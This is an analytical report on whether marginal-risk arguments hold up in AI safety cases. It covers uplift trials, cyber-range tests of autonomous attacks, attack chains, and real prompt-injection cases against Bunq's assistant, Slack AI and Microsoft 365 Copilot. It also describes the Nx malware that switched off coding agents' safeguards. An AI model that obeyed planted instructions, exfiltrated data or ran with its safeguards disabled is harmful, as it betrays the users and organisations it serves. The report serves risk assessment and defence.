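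The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five practical tasks that require skills with both beneficial and harmful uses. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught the volunteers how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed their work did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders, had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

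The researchers had preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them. Subtracting the internet group's rate from the AI group's gives a marginal risk of −1.4 percentage points, which a hasty developer could cite in a safety case as evidence that its model adds no risk.

The trial can't support such a strong conclusion. It had nine successes in total, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, but also with AI raising it from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent, a rise that would have exceeded the invented developer's 10-point limit.

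The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates observed, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A null result can still rule out very large effects. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a prediction that the models of mid-2025 would make beginners ten times as likely to succeed.

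The study also found some signs of a smaller benefit. On one of the more basic tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A count of successes doesn't show whether people got further before giving up, which might matter a good deal for someone with more than eight weeks.

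How far the result generalizes depends on which models and people the researchers tested. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, so the trial came closer to measuring inherent risk than residual risk. That made it a more severe test, since the public versions would presumably have helped the volunteers less. But the volunteers were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. We can learn little from their results about the well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

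The result also depends on which models were tested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the volunteers' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many volunteers had gone wrong before practical skill mattered, at a planning step that they could have done entirely on a computer, and that the models had often given them bad advice. The null result therefore doesn't prove, as some readers had thought, that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can pass on. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in that advice, so a safety case for a 2026 model that relies on the 2025 trial is probably using outdated evidence.

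Trials on a computer have given very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent across a set of biology tests. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5. The bottom of that interval is about as high as the top of the laboratory trial's range. The two studies measured different outcomes, since this one marked answers and the laboratory trial assessed physical work. An assessor who cited only one of them could make similar technology look either dangerous or almost useless.

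*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for such studies. It favors describing how AI changes what people do. For instance, some volunteers lost time because the AI gave them false details about the equipment. The paper adds that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer from these studies. That is hard to reconcile with safety cases, which exist to inform such decisions. But descriptions of this kind would help an assessor judge whether the obstacle that stopped the volunteers is likely to stop users of the next model.

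### When search includes AI

The control group in an uplift trial usually has access to the internet. A few years ago, this was a reasonable approximation of a world without AI. Now search engines show AI summaries with their results, and people use AI to write many of the pages in those results.

A field experiment on Google Search, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, shows the scale of the change. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Indian School of Business registered it for early 2026 and planned to divide about 1,500 people into three groups. The control group would see the standard AI summaries, because an ordinary search now includes them. To create a group without the summaries, the researchers had to build a browser extension that hides them.

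Hong and colleagues did something similar, using firewalls to block both chatbots and AI summaries. Four of the 76 people in their internet group still reported occasional use of AI tools, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, points to the same difficulty. People in a control group can use a chatbot at home, whereas patients in most drug trials can't get the drug outside the trial. *STREAM* also mentions that Anthropic, in 2025, defined its control condition as "2023 level online resources". Removing every page written with a chatbot since 2023 is much harder than blocking the chatbots.

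If the control group gets help from AI, the measured difference shrinks. Suppose AI summaries help the hypothetical developer's control group, so that 12 in 100 break into the practice network instead of 4. The measured difference falls from 16 points to 8, and the developer's rule no longer requires stronger safeguards. The model is just as dangerous, but the trial now uses a post-AI baseline instead of a pre-AI one, possibly without anyone noticing.

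Deliberately choosing a post-AI control group is legitimate. A trial could also compare three groups, one with the internet stripped of AI as far as possible, one with the models already available, and one with the new model. That would show both how much AI adds and how much the new model adds, but it would need considerably more volunteers, since 153 people were too few to compare even two groups with much precision.

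### Modelled estimates

A trial measures how likely a person is to succeed at a task. Risk also depends on how many people try, how often they try and how much harm they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates all of these for each of nine types of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get the expected economic damage per year.

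The number of attackers and how often they try can matter more than their success rate, which is what a trial measures. If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 4 per cent of the time and do £50,000 of damage with each success, the expected damage is £2 million a year. Suppose AI raises the success rate to 6 per cent, draws in 50 more attackers and lets everyone make 20 attempts a year. The expected damage rises to £9 million, four and a half times as much, although a trial would have shown only that each attempt was one and a half times as likely to succeed.

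The researchers use a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques to break each attack into steps, then estimate figures for each step for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Next, they estimate how each figure would change if attackers had AI that could solve problems of a given difficulty on two public tests of hacking skill. Finally, they use a computer to draw many random values from the range of each estimate and combine them to produce a spread of possible totals.

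In the models, the AI of the time raised the total risk above the baseline for seven of the nine types of attack. None of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the increase. The increase was significantly larger for AI that could reliably do every task in the two tests.

These results depend on judgement at nearly every step. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one type of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover all nine types, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. Where the researchers could compare the models with the human experts, the models predicted a lower total risk, and with more certainty. The gap widened on harder test problems, where a developer of a new model would most need a reliable figure.

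The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published them so that critics could identify which figure they disputed. This is more useful than a safety case that calls the added risk "low", because readers can't tell which of the four factors "low" refers to.

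The no-AI baseline will become harder to estimate as attackers adopt AI, because new incident records will include attacks that used it. An assessor who wants a baseline for 2027 will have to rely on old records or adjust new ones, and neither will show how attackers without AI would have fared against the defences of 2027.

### Comparing systems without a right answer

A firm that replaces an existing process with AI often cannot tell whether either gives correct results. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) give four reasons in *MARIA*. The truth may be unknowable, as when a court detains someone and nobody can find out what that person would have done if released. It may take years to emerge, or cost too much to establish. An organisation may also prefer not to find out, for instance because its staff do not want anyone to measure their accuracy.

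Their framework compares the old and new systems on three properties an assessor can observe. The first is predictability, meaning whether a system gives the same answer when a case is repeated or reworded. The second is capability, which includes scores on standard tests, speed, and agreement with human reviewers. The third is "interaction dominance", which is measured by having the systems compete in simple games, such as trying to change each other's stated beliefs.

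The framework treats risk as a list of separate quantities, including safety, security, fairness and privacy, and measures the difference between systems on each. An assessor may call one system better overall only if it is no worse on any of the chosen measures and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the assessor must report that the systems are not comparable. This is sensible because an average could hide a serious loss of security behind a gain in speed.

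Chen and colleagues tried the first half of the method on an organisation that had two people score each application and wanted to replace one with a language model. Like the human reviewers, the model was consistent with itself, though it was slightly more sensitive to rewording. It agreed with human reviewers less often than they agreed with each other. There were signs that the new arrangement might favour large suppliers. It was faster but introduced new weaknesses, including prompt injection and data leaks. Under the framework's own rule, such mixed results would not justify calling the new arrangement better.

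In the similar test on government bids, Lee and colleagues found slightly less inconsistency with the model than without it, and concluded that the new arrangement was no worse. The two tests do not contradict each other, because they used different cases and measures, but they show how much a verdict of "no worse" can depend on what the assessor measures.

This kind of comparison would miss some failures. If both systems make the same mistake, the difference between them is zero. Chen and colleagues also warn that agreement means little if one system learned from the other's data, since a model trained on past decisions would reproduce the old reviewers' errors and score well for doing so. A few hundred test cases are also unlikely to include a harm that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

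The researchers assume that the model has not learned to repeat the faults in past decisions, that the existing process carries a tolerable level of risk, and that the AI brings no new kinds of risk that would overwhelm the existing safeguards. The last assumption is close to premise 3 of the security team's argument, that the assistant offers an attacker nothing that the mailbox does not. An applicant who hid instructions to the model in a bid might get the same undeserved high mark every time the assessor repeated the test, so the system would appear consistent.

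## How attackers chain minor weaknesses

Most serious intrusions take several steps, each giving the attacker access that the next one requires. An attack chain is a sequence of such steps that ends in harm no single step could cause. A firm that assesses its components separately can have good reasons to approve every one and still be vulnerable to a chain that exploits several of them.

### Attack graphs

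Security analysts map possible chains with an attack graph, in which points represent the attacker's positions and arrows represent steps between them. A position is what the attacker can do at a given moment, such as write to an employee or open that employee's files. Each step has preconditions the attacker must meet before trying it, and yields a new position if it succeeds. An attack is a path from the attacker's starting position to one where the attacker can cause harm. An attack graph shows more clearly than an attack tree that one position, such as control of an employee's account, can lead to many different attacks.

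Suppose the firm with the mail assistant now plans a second AI tool, a helpdesk agent that gives employees access to shared folders when they ask. The agent reads no mail, so a stranger can't send it a prompt injection, and only people logged in to the firm's network can use it. Before the agent arrives, the firm's graph includes this path, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Precondition | New position | Chance of success |
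|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take over an employee's account | Can write to staff | Can open that employee's files | 0.3 |
| 2. Widen the account's access | Controls an employee's account | Can open the client archive | 0.1 |
| 3. Copy the archive out unnoticed | Can open the client archive | Holds the clients' files | 0.5 |

The attacker needs all three steps, so the chance of completing the path is

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015

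The agent opens a second way through the middle step. Someone who controls an employee's account can ask it for the client archive, and suppose that it wrongly agrees 60 per cent of the time. If the two ways through are independent, the middle step's chance of success is now

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64

and the chance of completing the path is

0.3 × 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.096

which is more than six times the old figure.

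The agent adds 0.081 to the chance of losing the client archive, even though nobody can attack it from outside the firm. The attacker reaches it from inside, after completing the first step. A ranking by exposure to outsiders would put the agent last, far below the mailbox.

The size of the increase depends on which step the new component helps with. Here is the same 0.6 chance applied to each of the three steps in turn:

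| Step with a second way through it | That step's chance of success | Chance of completing the path | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 becomes 0.72 | 0.036 | 2.4 times |
| Middle | 0.1 becomes 0.64 | 0.096 | 6.4 times |
| Last | 0.5 becomes 0.80 | 0.024 | 1.6 times |

The component does the most harm at the step the firm had defended best. An assessor who follows premise 1 of the team's argument and starts from the firm's weakest point is likely to look in the wrong place.

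Multiplying the three figures is correct only if each is the chance of success among attackers who have completed the earlier steps. Multiplying averages over all attackers can give a badly wrong result. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and have chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 at the three steps, and the other half have chances of 0.1, 0 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.015. But the skilled attackers complete the path with a chance of 0.08 and the others never do, so the overall chance is 0.04. A firm that tested each step on a fresh group of people would miss this, because the people who get past the first step in a real attack are better than average at the second.

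### Scoring one weakness at a time

Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, to help decide which software flaws to repair first. The score depends partly on what access an attacker needs beforehand, so a flaw scores lower if only an administrator can exploit it than if anyone on the internet can. This is reasonable for a flaw considered alone, but in a chain, another flaw can give the attacker administrator rights, and the lower score then understates the danger.

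CVSS is designed to rate individual flaws and has no formal metric for "vulnerability chaining", but FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) allows analysts to also score a chain if they list each flaw and its score beside the combined score. Suppose anyone can reach one flaw over the internet but it does little damage, while a second flaw gives complete control but only to someone who already has an account. An analyst can score the pair as a single weakness that gives a stranger complete control.

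This helps only after someone has noticed the chain. Scoring doesn't include a search for chains, and an analyst at a software company usually can't know what else each customer has installed.

Tests of AI models can have the same gap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* criticises current practice for measuring capabilities in isolation and ignoring how they interact to cause harm. Its risk models suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting in, running their own code and doing the final damage. Gains at separate steps multiply, so if an AI model multiplied the chance of success at each of three steps by 1.5, an attacker would be about 3.4 times as likely to complete the attack.

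### Two documented chains

In September 2024, attackers broke into several organisations through appliances made by the software company Ivanti. *Threat Actors Chained Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Cloud Service Applications* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes four flaws that the attackers combined into two chains. One flaw gave outsiders access to restricted features, while two others worked only for someone who already had administrator rights.

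In the first chain, the attackers got in from outside, ran their own code and, in some cases, stole and decrypted administrator passwords. They then logged in and exploited one of the administrator-only flaws to run commands from a more powerful account. At one organisation, they then reached two other servers.

A marginal risk argument about the administrator-only flaws fails here because another flaw gave the attackers a route to administrator rights. An assessor who looked only at the administrator-only flaws could have reasoned that they add almost no risk, since administrators can already do almost anything on the appliance. The case doesn't show that a chain of purely trivial flaws can bring down a network, though, because the flaw that gave outsiders access was serious by itself.

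The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a chain of less obvious weaknesses in its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using AI models to attack a test copy of the institute's research platform. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a path of five independent steps that let such a user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. The search cost less than £150 in model usage. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The weakness also affected the live platform, and the institute has since fixed it.

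The exercise also showed that isolated ratings can be too high. Models that only read the source code produced the most warnings marked "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit in practice, in some cases because another part of the system guarded against them. Someone who rates a component alone can overlook a neighbouring part that makes it safe as easily as one that makes it dangerous.

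### AI models on simulated networks

AISI also tests whether models can carry out whole chains without human help. It builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and gives a model network access and a goal. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success on the range The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range that no model had completed before.

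Small gains at each step can have a large effect on a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4 per cent to finish 6 times in 10. The real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. But an assessor who tested one step at a time could dismiss a rise from 96 to 98 per cent, even though it would roughly double the chance of completing the attack.

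The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines.

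Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy has none. The model starts with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
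|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be surprising if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent.

The rate on a real network could be quite different. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so users of the public versions should not expect the same results. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which AISI had not intended. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do after gaining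 a foothold than of its chances in a complete attack from outside.

Some of the other differences may make real firms easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that many companies keep running. Zorz notes that AISI also said better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The network was small and had no cloud services, and it's hard to say whether that made it easier or harder to attack than a real firm's.

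A separate test suggests the gap between the models is large but less absolute than it looks in the table. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that average success on a set of multi-stage attacks rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A single range can exaggerate such a difference because a model that gets stuck just before the end counts as a complete failure.

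### Labour as a safeguard

An assessor who finds a possible chain may dismiss it as too much work for anyone to exploit. This used to be a reasonable argument. Herley's condition for a profitable attack implies that a criminal who wants money will leave a path alone if an attempt costs more than it earns on average.

Suppose the firm's client archive is worth £20,000 to a criminal. A human specialist would charge £1,500 to attempt the three-step path, and an AI system could attempt it for £150 with the same chance of success.

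| | Average gain per attempt | Profit using the specialist | Profit using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the helpdesk agent | £300 | −£1,200 | £150 |
| With the helpdesk agent | £1,920 | £420 | £1,770 |

If attackers have to rely on specialists and the firm has no helpdesk agent, the attack path exists, but nobody seeking profit will try it. Cheap attempts make the path profitable even if the firm changes nothing. Adding the helpdesk agent makes it profitable even for criminals without AI. A team that assumed a fixed number of attempts would therefore underestimate the risk its new component adds, because the component also affects whether anyone tries the attack.

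AI also makes a path easier to find. If there are four ways through each of three steps, the graph contains 64 paths, and a fifth way through one step adds 16 more. A person is likely to check the obvious ones and stop. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC describes the AI tools attackers now use as fast, cheap to run, exhaustive in their searches and quick to learn from failure.

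The NCSC's account also shows how premise 3, that the new component offers an attacker nothing new, can mislead, because a tool can increase the number of attacks without making new kinds of attack possible. The agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach, but it still saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026.

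One attacker's work can also make the next attack cheaper. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers saw an AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made against the same target. A firm that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may leave the next intruder with some of the work already done.

Safeguards on the leading models offer some protection, but attackers can turn to open-weight models. AISI found that these had narrowed the gap with the best models on cyber tasks. In its 2025 tests, they trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

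In a study of computing budgets, AISI found that each doubling of a model's budget per attempt raised its success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A hard enough chain can therefore still cost an attacker more than it is worth. A safety case that relies on this cost should state it as an amount of money and give the date of the estimate and the model it assumes. The time a human expert would need was once a fair measure of the obstacle, but it is now a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

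### Unused flaws and broken paths

Earlier work cited by Allodi and colleagues found that, on the web, attackers never use most of the flaws that researchers record. Recent events also give some support to the view that finding flaws does not by itself lead to attacks. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that, by 22 September 2026, software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates for months without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, Martin wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found.

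The NCSC's later report of a marked rise doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it concerned attacks that used AI, and some of those may have replaced manual ones. An assessor who draws an attack graph and treats every path as a likely attack will overestimate the risk. Adding up the paths' probabilities exaggerates it further, because many paths share steps and tend to succeed or fail together.

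Defenders also have an advantage that attackers lack. The attacker has to complete every step of a path, while the defender can stop the attack by blocking one. Suppose the firm limits how much data any account can copy out in a day, which reduces the chance of success at the last step from 0.5 to 0.05. Even with the helpdesk agent, the chance of completing the path is then

0.3 × 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.0096

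which is lower than the 0.015 the firm started with. The firm is safer with both the agent and the limit than it was with neither. It would be safer still with the limit alone, at 0.0015, so the agent continues to multiply the risk by more than six. Whether the team can count the limit in the agent's favour depends on whether the firm would have introduced it anyway.

Blocking a step works only if the attacker has no way round it. Before the firm added the agent, it could have closed the path completely by repairing the single weakness in the middle step. Now the same repair only lowers the attacker's chance of completing the path from 0.096 to 0.09, because the attacker can go through the agent instead. Adding the agent has made the repair much less useful, although the repair itself is no weaker.

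Each step is also a chance for the defender to notice the attack. If every step of a five-step path has a 20 per cent chance of raising an alarm in time for staff to intervene, the defender will stop about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Three of the organisations in the Ivanti case stopped the intruders this way. One did so after an administrator noticed unfamiliar user accounts, another after its security software raised an alert, and the third by watching for signs that the first two had found. The NCSC considers current AI attack tools easy to detect but warns that future ones may be stealthier.

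Detection only counts as a mitigation if it works against the attack being considered. When AISI attacked its own cloud platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one correctly identified some of it. Nobody responded to alerts on Zero Energy, so its success rates don't reflect one of the main advantages a real firm might have. RAND calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI had planned to include them in future work. A firm can already run a small test of this kind on a copy of its own network, with its security staff on duty. AISI's exercise on its own platform cost less than £1,000 in model time, though its engineers also put a lot of effort into separating real findings from false ones.

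## AI assistants that inherit their user's permissions

The security team also argues that the mail assistant adds no risk because it runs with the employee's own permissions. It can open only the mail and files that the employee can already open, so nobody gains new access. This is probably the form of the marginal risk argument that companies use most when they deploy AI tools internally.

The claim that an assistant can open only files its user may already open is often true, and an administrator can check it. If it holds, the assistant doesn't increase the number of files the two can open between them. But the claim doesn't cover who chooses which files to open or where the contents go afterwards. The employee made both choices before the launch, whereas now anyone who can get text into the assistant's input may influence them.

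### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any documents it needs for the answer as one sequence of text. It has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from reference material, and prompt injection exploits this. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in text that the model reads while working for someone else. The agent then follows the instruction with the user's privileges, and the user never sees the attack, as McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all large language models.

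Long before chatbots existed, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate rights that acts for someone without them. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to its operator's billing records. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records without exceeding its own permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

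This can happen even if access doesn't change. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers questions about a customer's account. The implied comparison is with the ordinary app, which shows the customer the same transactions. The ordinary app kept text from strangers, in the description field of a transfer, separate from messages that appear to come from the bank, but the assistant combined them. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which the attacker sent the target €0.02 with an instruction in the description. When the target asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the instruction and delivered a personalised phishing message. Their company, Blue41, worked with Bunq to secure the assistant. The attack was a proof of concept and had no real victims.

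| Question | Ordinary app | App with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the customer's transactions? | The customer | The customer |
| Who can write text that appears among them? | Anyone who sends money | Anyone who sends money |
| Who can influence messages that seem to come from the bank? | The bank | The bank and anyone who sends money |

An audit of permissions would cover the first row and perhaps the second, and would find no difference in either.

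### Slack AI

Slack, a workplace messaging service, has an AI feature that uses a company's messages to answer questions. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor reported that an attacker could use the feature to steal private data. Slack replied that every member of a workspace can search and read messages in public channels, and that "this is intended behavior." Slack judged the report by who was allowed to read what, which is also the criterion in the "no new access" argument, though it did not claim that the feature was no riskier than ordinary search.

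Slack AI drew on both public channels, including ones the user had never joined, and the user's own private channels, and it could put links in its answers. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* demonstrates how an attacker with an account in the workspace could exploit this. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel that had no other members. A user then asked Slack AI for an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another) that the user had saved in a private channel. The model received both the key and the attacker's instruction, and it followed the instruction. It answered with a false error message containing a link that would have sent the key to the attacker if the user had clicked it.

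The attacker never had access to the private channel, and Slack AI gave the user only what the user could already read. The answer cited only the private channel as its source, so the user was unlikely to discover where the link came from. PromptArmor acknowledges that insiders had leaked data from Slack before. Those leaks are the natural baseline for this case, but an insider needs access to a channel before leaking from it.

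Slack told PromptArmor on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a fix the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attacker needed an account in the workspace, which was a real limit on the attack. However, Slack AI began reading uploaded files on 14 August, and PromptArmor thought an outsider might now only need to get an employee to upload a document with hidden instructions. This was a prediction, because PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change.

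### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It can access messages, chats and files according to the permissions an organisation has set (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026). The implied comparison is with an employee who searches the same material by hand. Copilot combined that material with incoming email, which anyone can send, and with features that can contact outside servers.

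In January 2025, the security company Aim reported an attack on Copilot that it named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), describes it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. In this attack, planted instructions make the assistant look up private data and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. EchoLeak needed no action from the user. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" and had repaired it by June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes what attackers could have done with the flaw but reports no actual theft.

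Two discoveries in 2026 weaken the reasonable defence that EchoLeak was a bug, since fixed by Microsoft, and that the assistant adds no risk when it works properly. In June, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws that could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a link. Microsoft rated this chain critical too. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, adds that the exposed data could include one-time login codes, so a thief might get into other accounts. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, and The Next Web points out that phishing filters were therefore unlikely to flag it.

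On 3 December, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three more attack chains in *ReLeak*, none of which needed a click. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, which the employee doesn't have to open. When the employee later asks Copilot for something that makes it search the mailbox, Copilot can find the email and follow the instructions. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three paths between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks that used them.

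Each repair blocked one route by which data could leave, but Copilot still read strangers' email alongside private files. Someone writing a safety case in the summer of 2025 could have correctly stated that Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak, but would have been wrong to conclude that email posed no risk through Copilot.

The comparison with phishing also fails here. A firm tolerates the risk of phishing partly because it trains employees to recognise suspicious messages. That training has no effect on an attack through a message that the assistant reads but no employee opens, so the assistant adds a route of attack that one of the firm's main mitigations doesn't cover.

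### Recall and the compromised computer

Another version of the argument assumes that an attacker already controls the computer. Malware running under a user's account can read whatever the user can, so a new feature supposedly adds no risk. The debate over Recall, which Microsoft announced for Windows in 2024, is a good test of this reasoning, although Microsoft reportedly made a different claim. According to Krebs on Security (2024), Microsoft said that Recall's data never left the computer and that attackers could not extract it even if they hacked the machine.

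Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, converts the image to text and stores the text in a database so the user can search their past activity. It records only what the user has already seen, but it puts months of that material, including web pages and messages the user never saved, in one place that malware could find.

Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft threat analyst, showed that any user of the computer could export the Recall database, even without administrator rights. *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* describes his test with ordinary data-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the malware had taken the Recall data. Beaumont found that several days of data took up less than 100 Kb, according to SecurityWeek. Uploading that at one megabit per second would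 take less than a second.

The "lost anyway" argument is right about the files on the disk and whatever the user types after the infection, because malware can capture both without Recall. But Recall also gives the attacker a record of what the user did before the infection. Suppose malware runs for ten minutes before the security software removes it, and Recall holds 60 working days of seven hours each. Without Recall, the attacker gets the saved files and ten minutes of activity. Recall adds a record of 25,200 minutes of earlier activity.

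The damage can also extend beyond the computer's owner. If an employee viewed customer records in a web browser, Recall could keep a copy that the company holding the records knew nothing about. According to Schneier's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* (2024), investigators can usually work out what an intruder might have seen from the intruder's level of access, but with Recall they have to consider everything that ever passed through the machine.

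Microsoft later overhauled Recall's security, with encryption and a protected area for the data. Alexander Hagenah, who had released a tool for extracting data from the first version, then showed that malware running under the user's account could still read text and screenshots once Recall had decrypted them. daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* reports that Microsoft closed the case because the behaviour was consistent with Recall's intended protections. Beaumont's and Hagenah's attacks were demonstrations, so they show what a thief could take but not how often such thefts happen.

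### The Nx attack

In August 2025, criminals used AI assistants against real victims. Many software developers install command-line AI tools that can read files and run programs on their computers. The implied comparison is again with a computer that is already compromised, since a tool with the developer's permissions can't open anything that malware under the same account couldn't.

Attackers took over Nx, a popular package that developers use to build software, and published versions containing malware. The malware searched each computer for passwords and keys. It also checked whether the victim had installed AI tools from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and if it found one, it asked the tool to look for valuable files. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* explains that the malware started these tools with settings that switched off their usual safeguards.

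The malware gave the tools their instructions directly, so it didn't need prompt injection. The tools were still confused deputies, because they used a developer's permissions on behalf of a criminal. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own.

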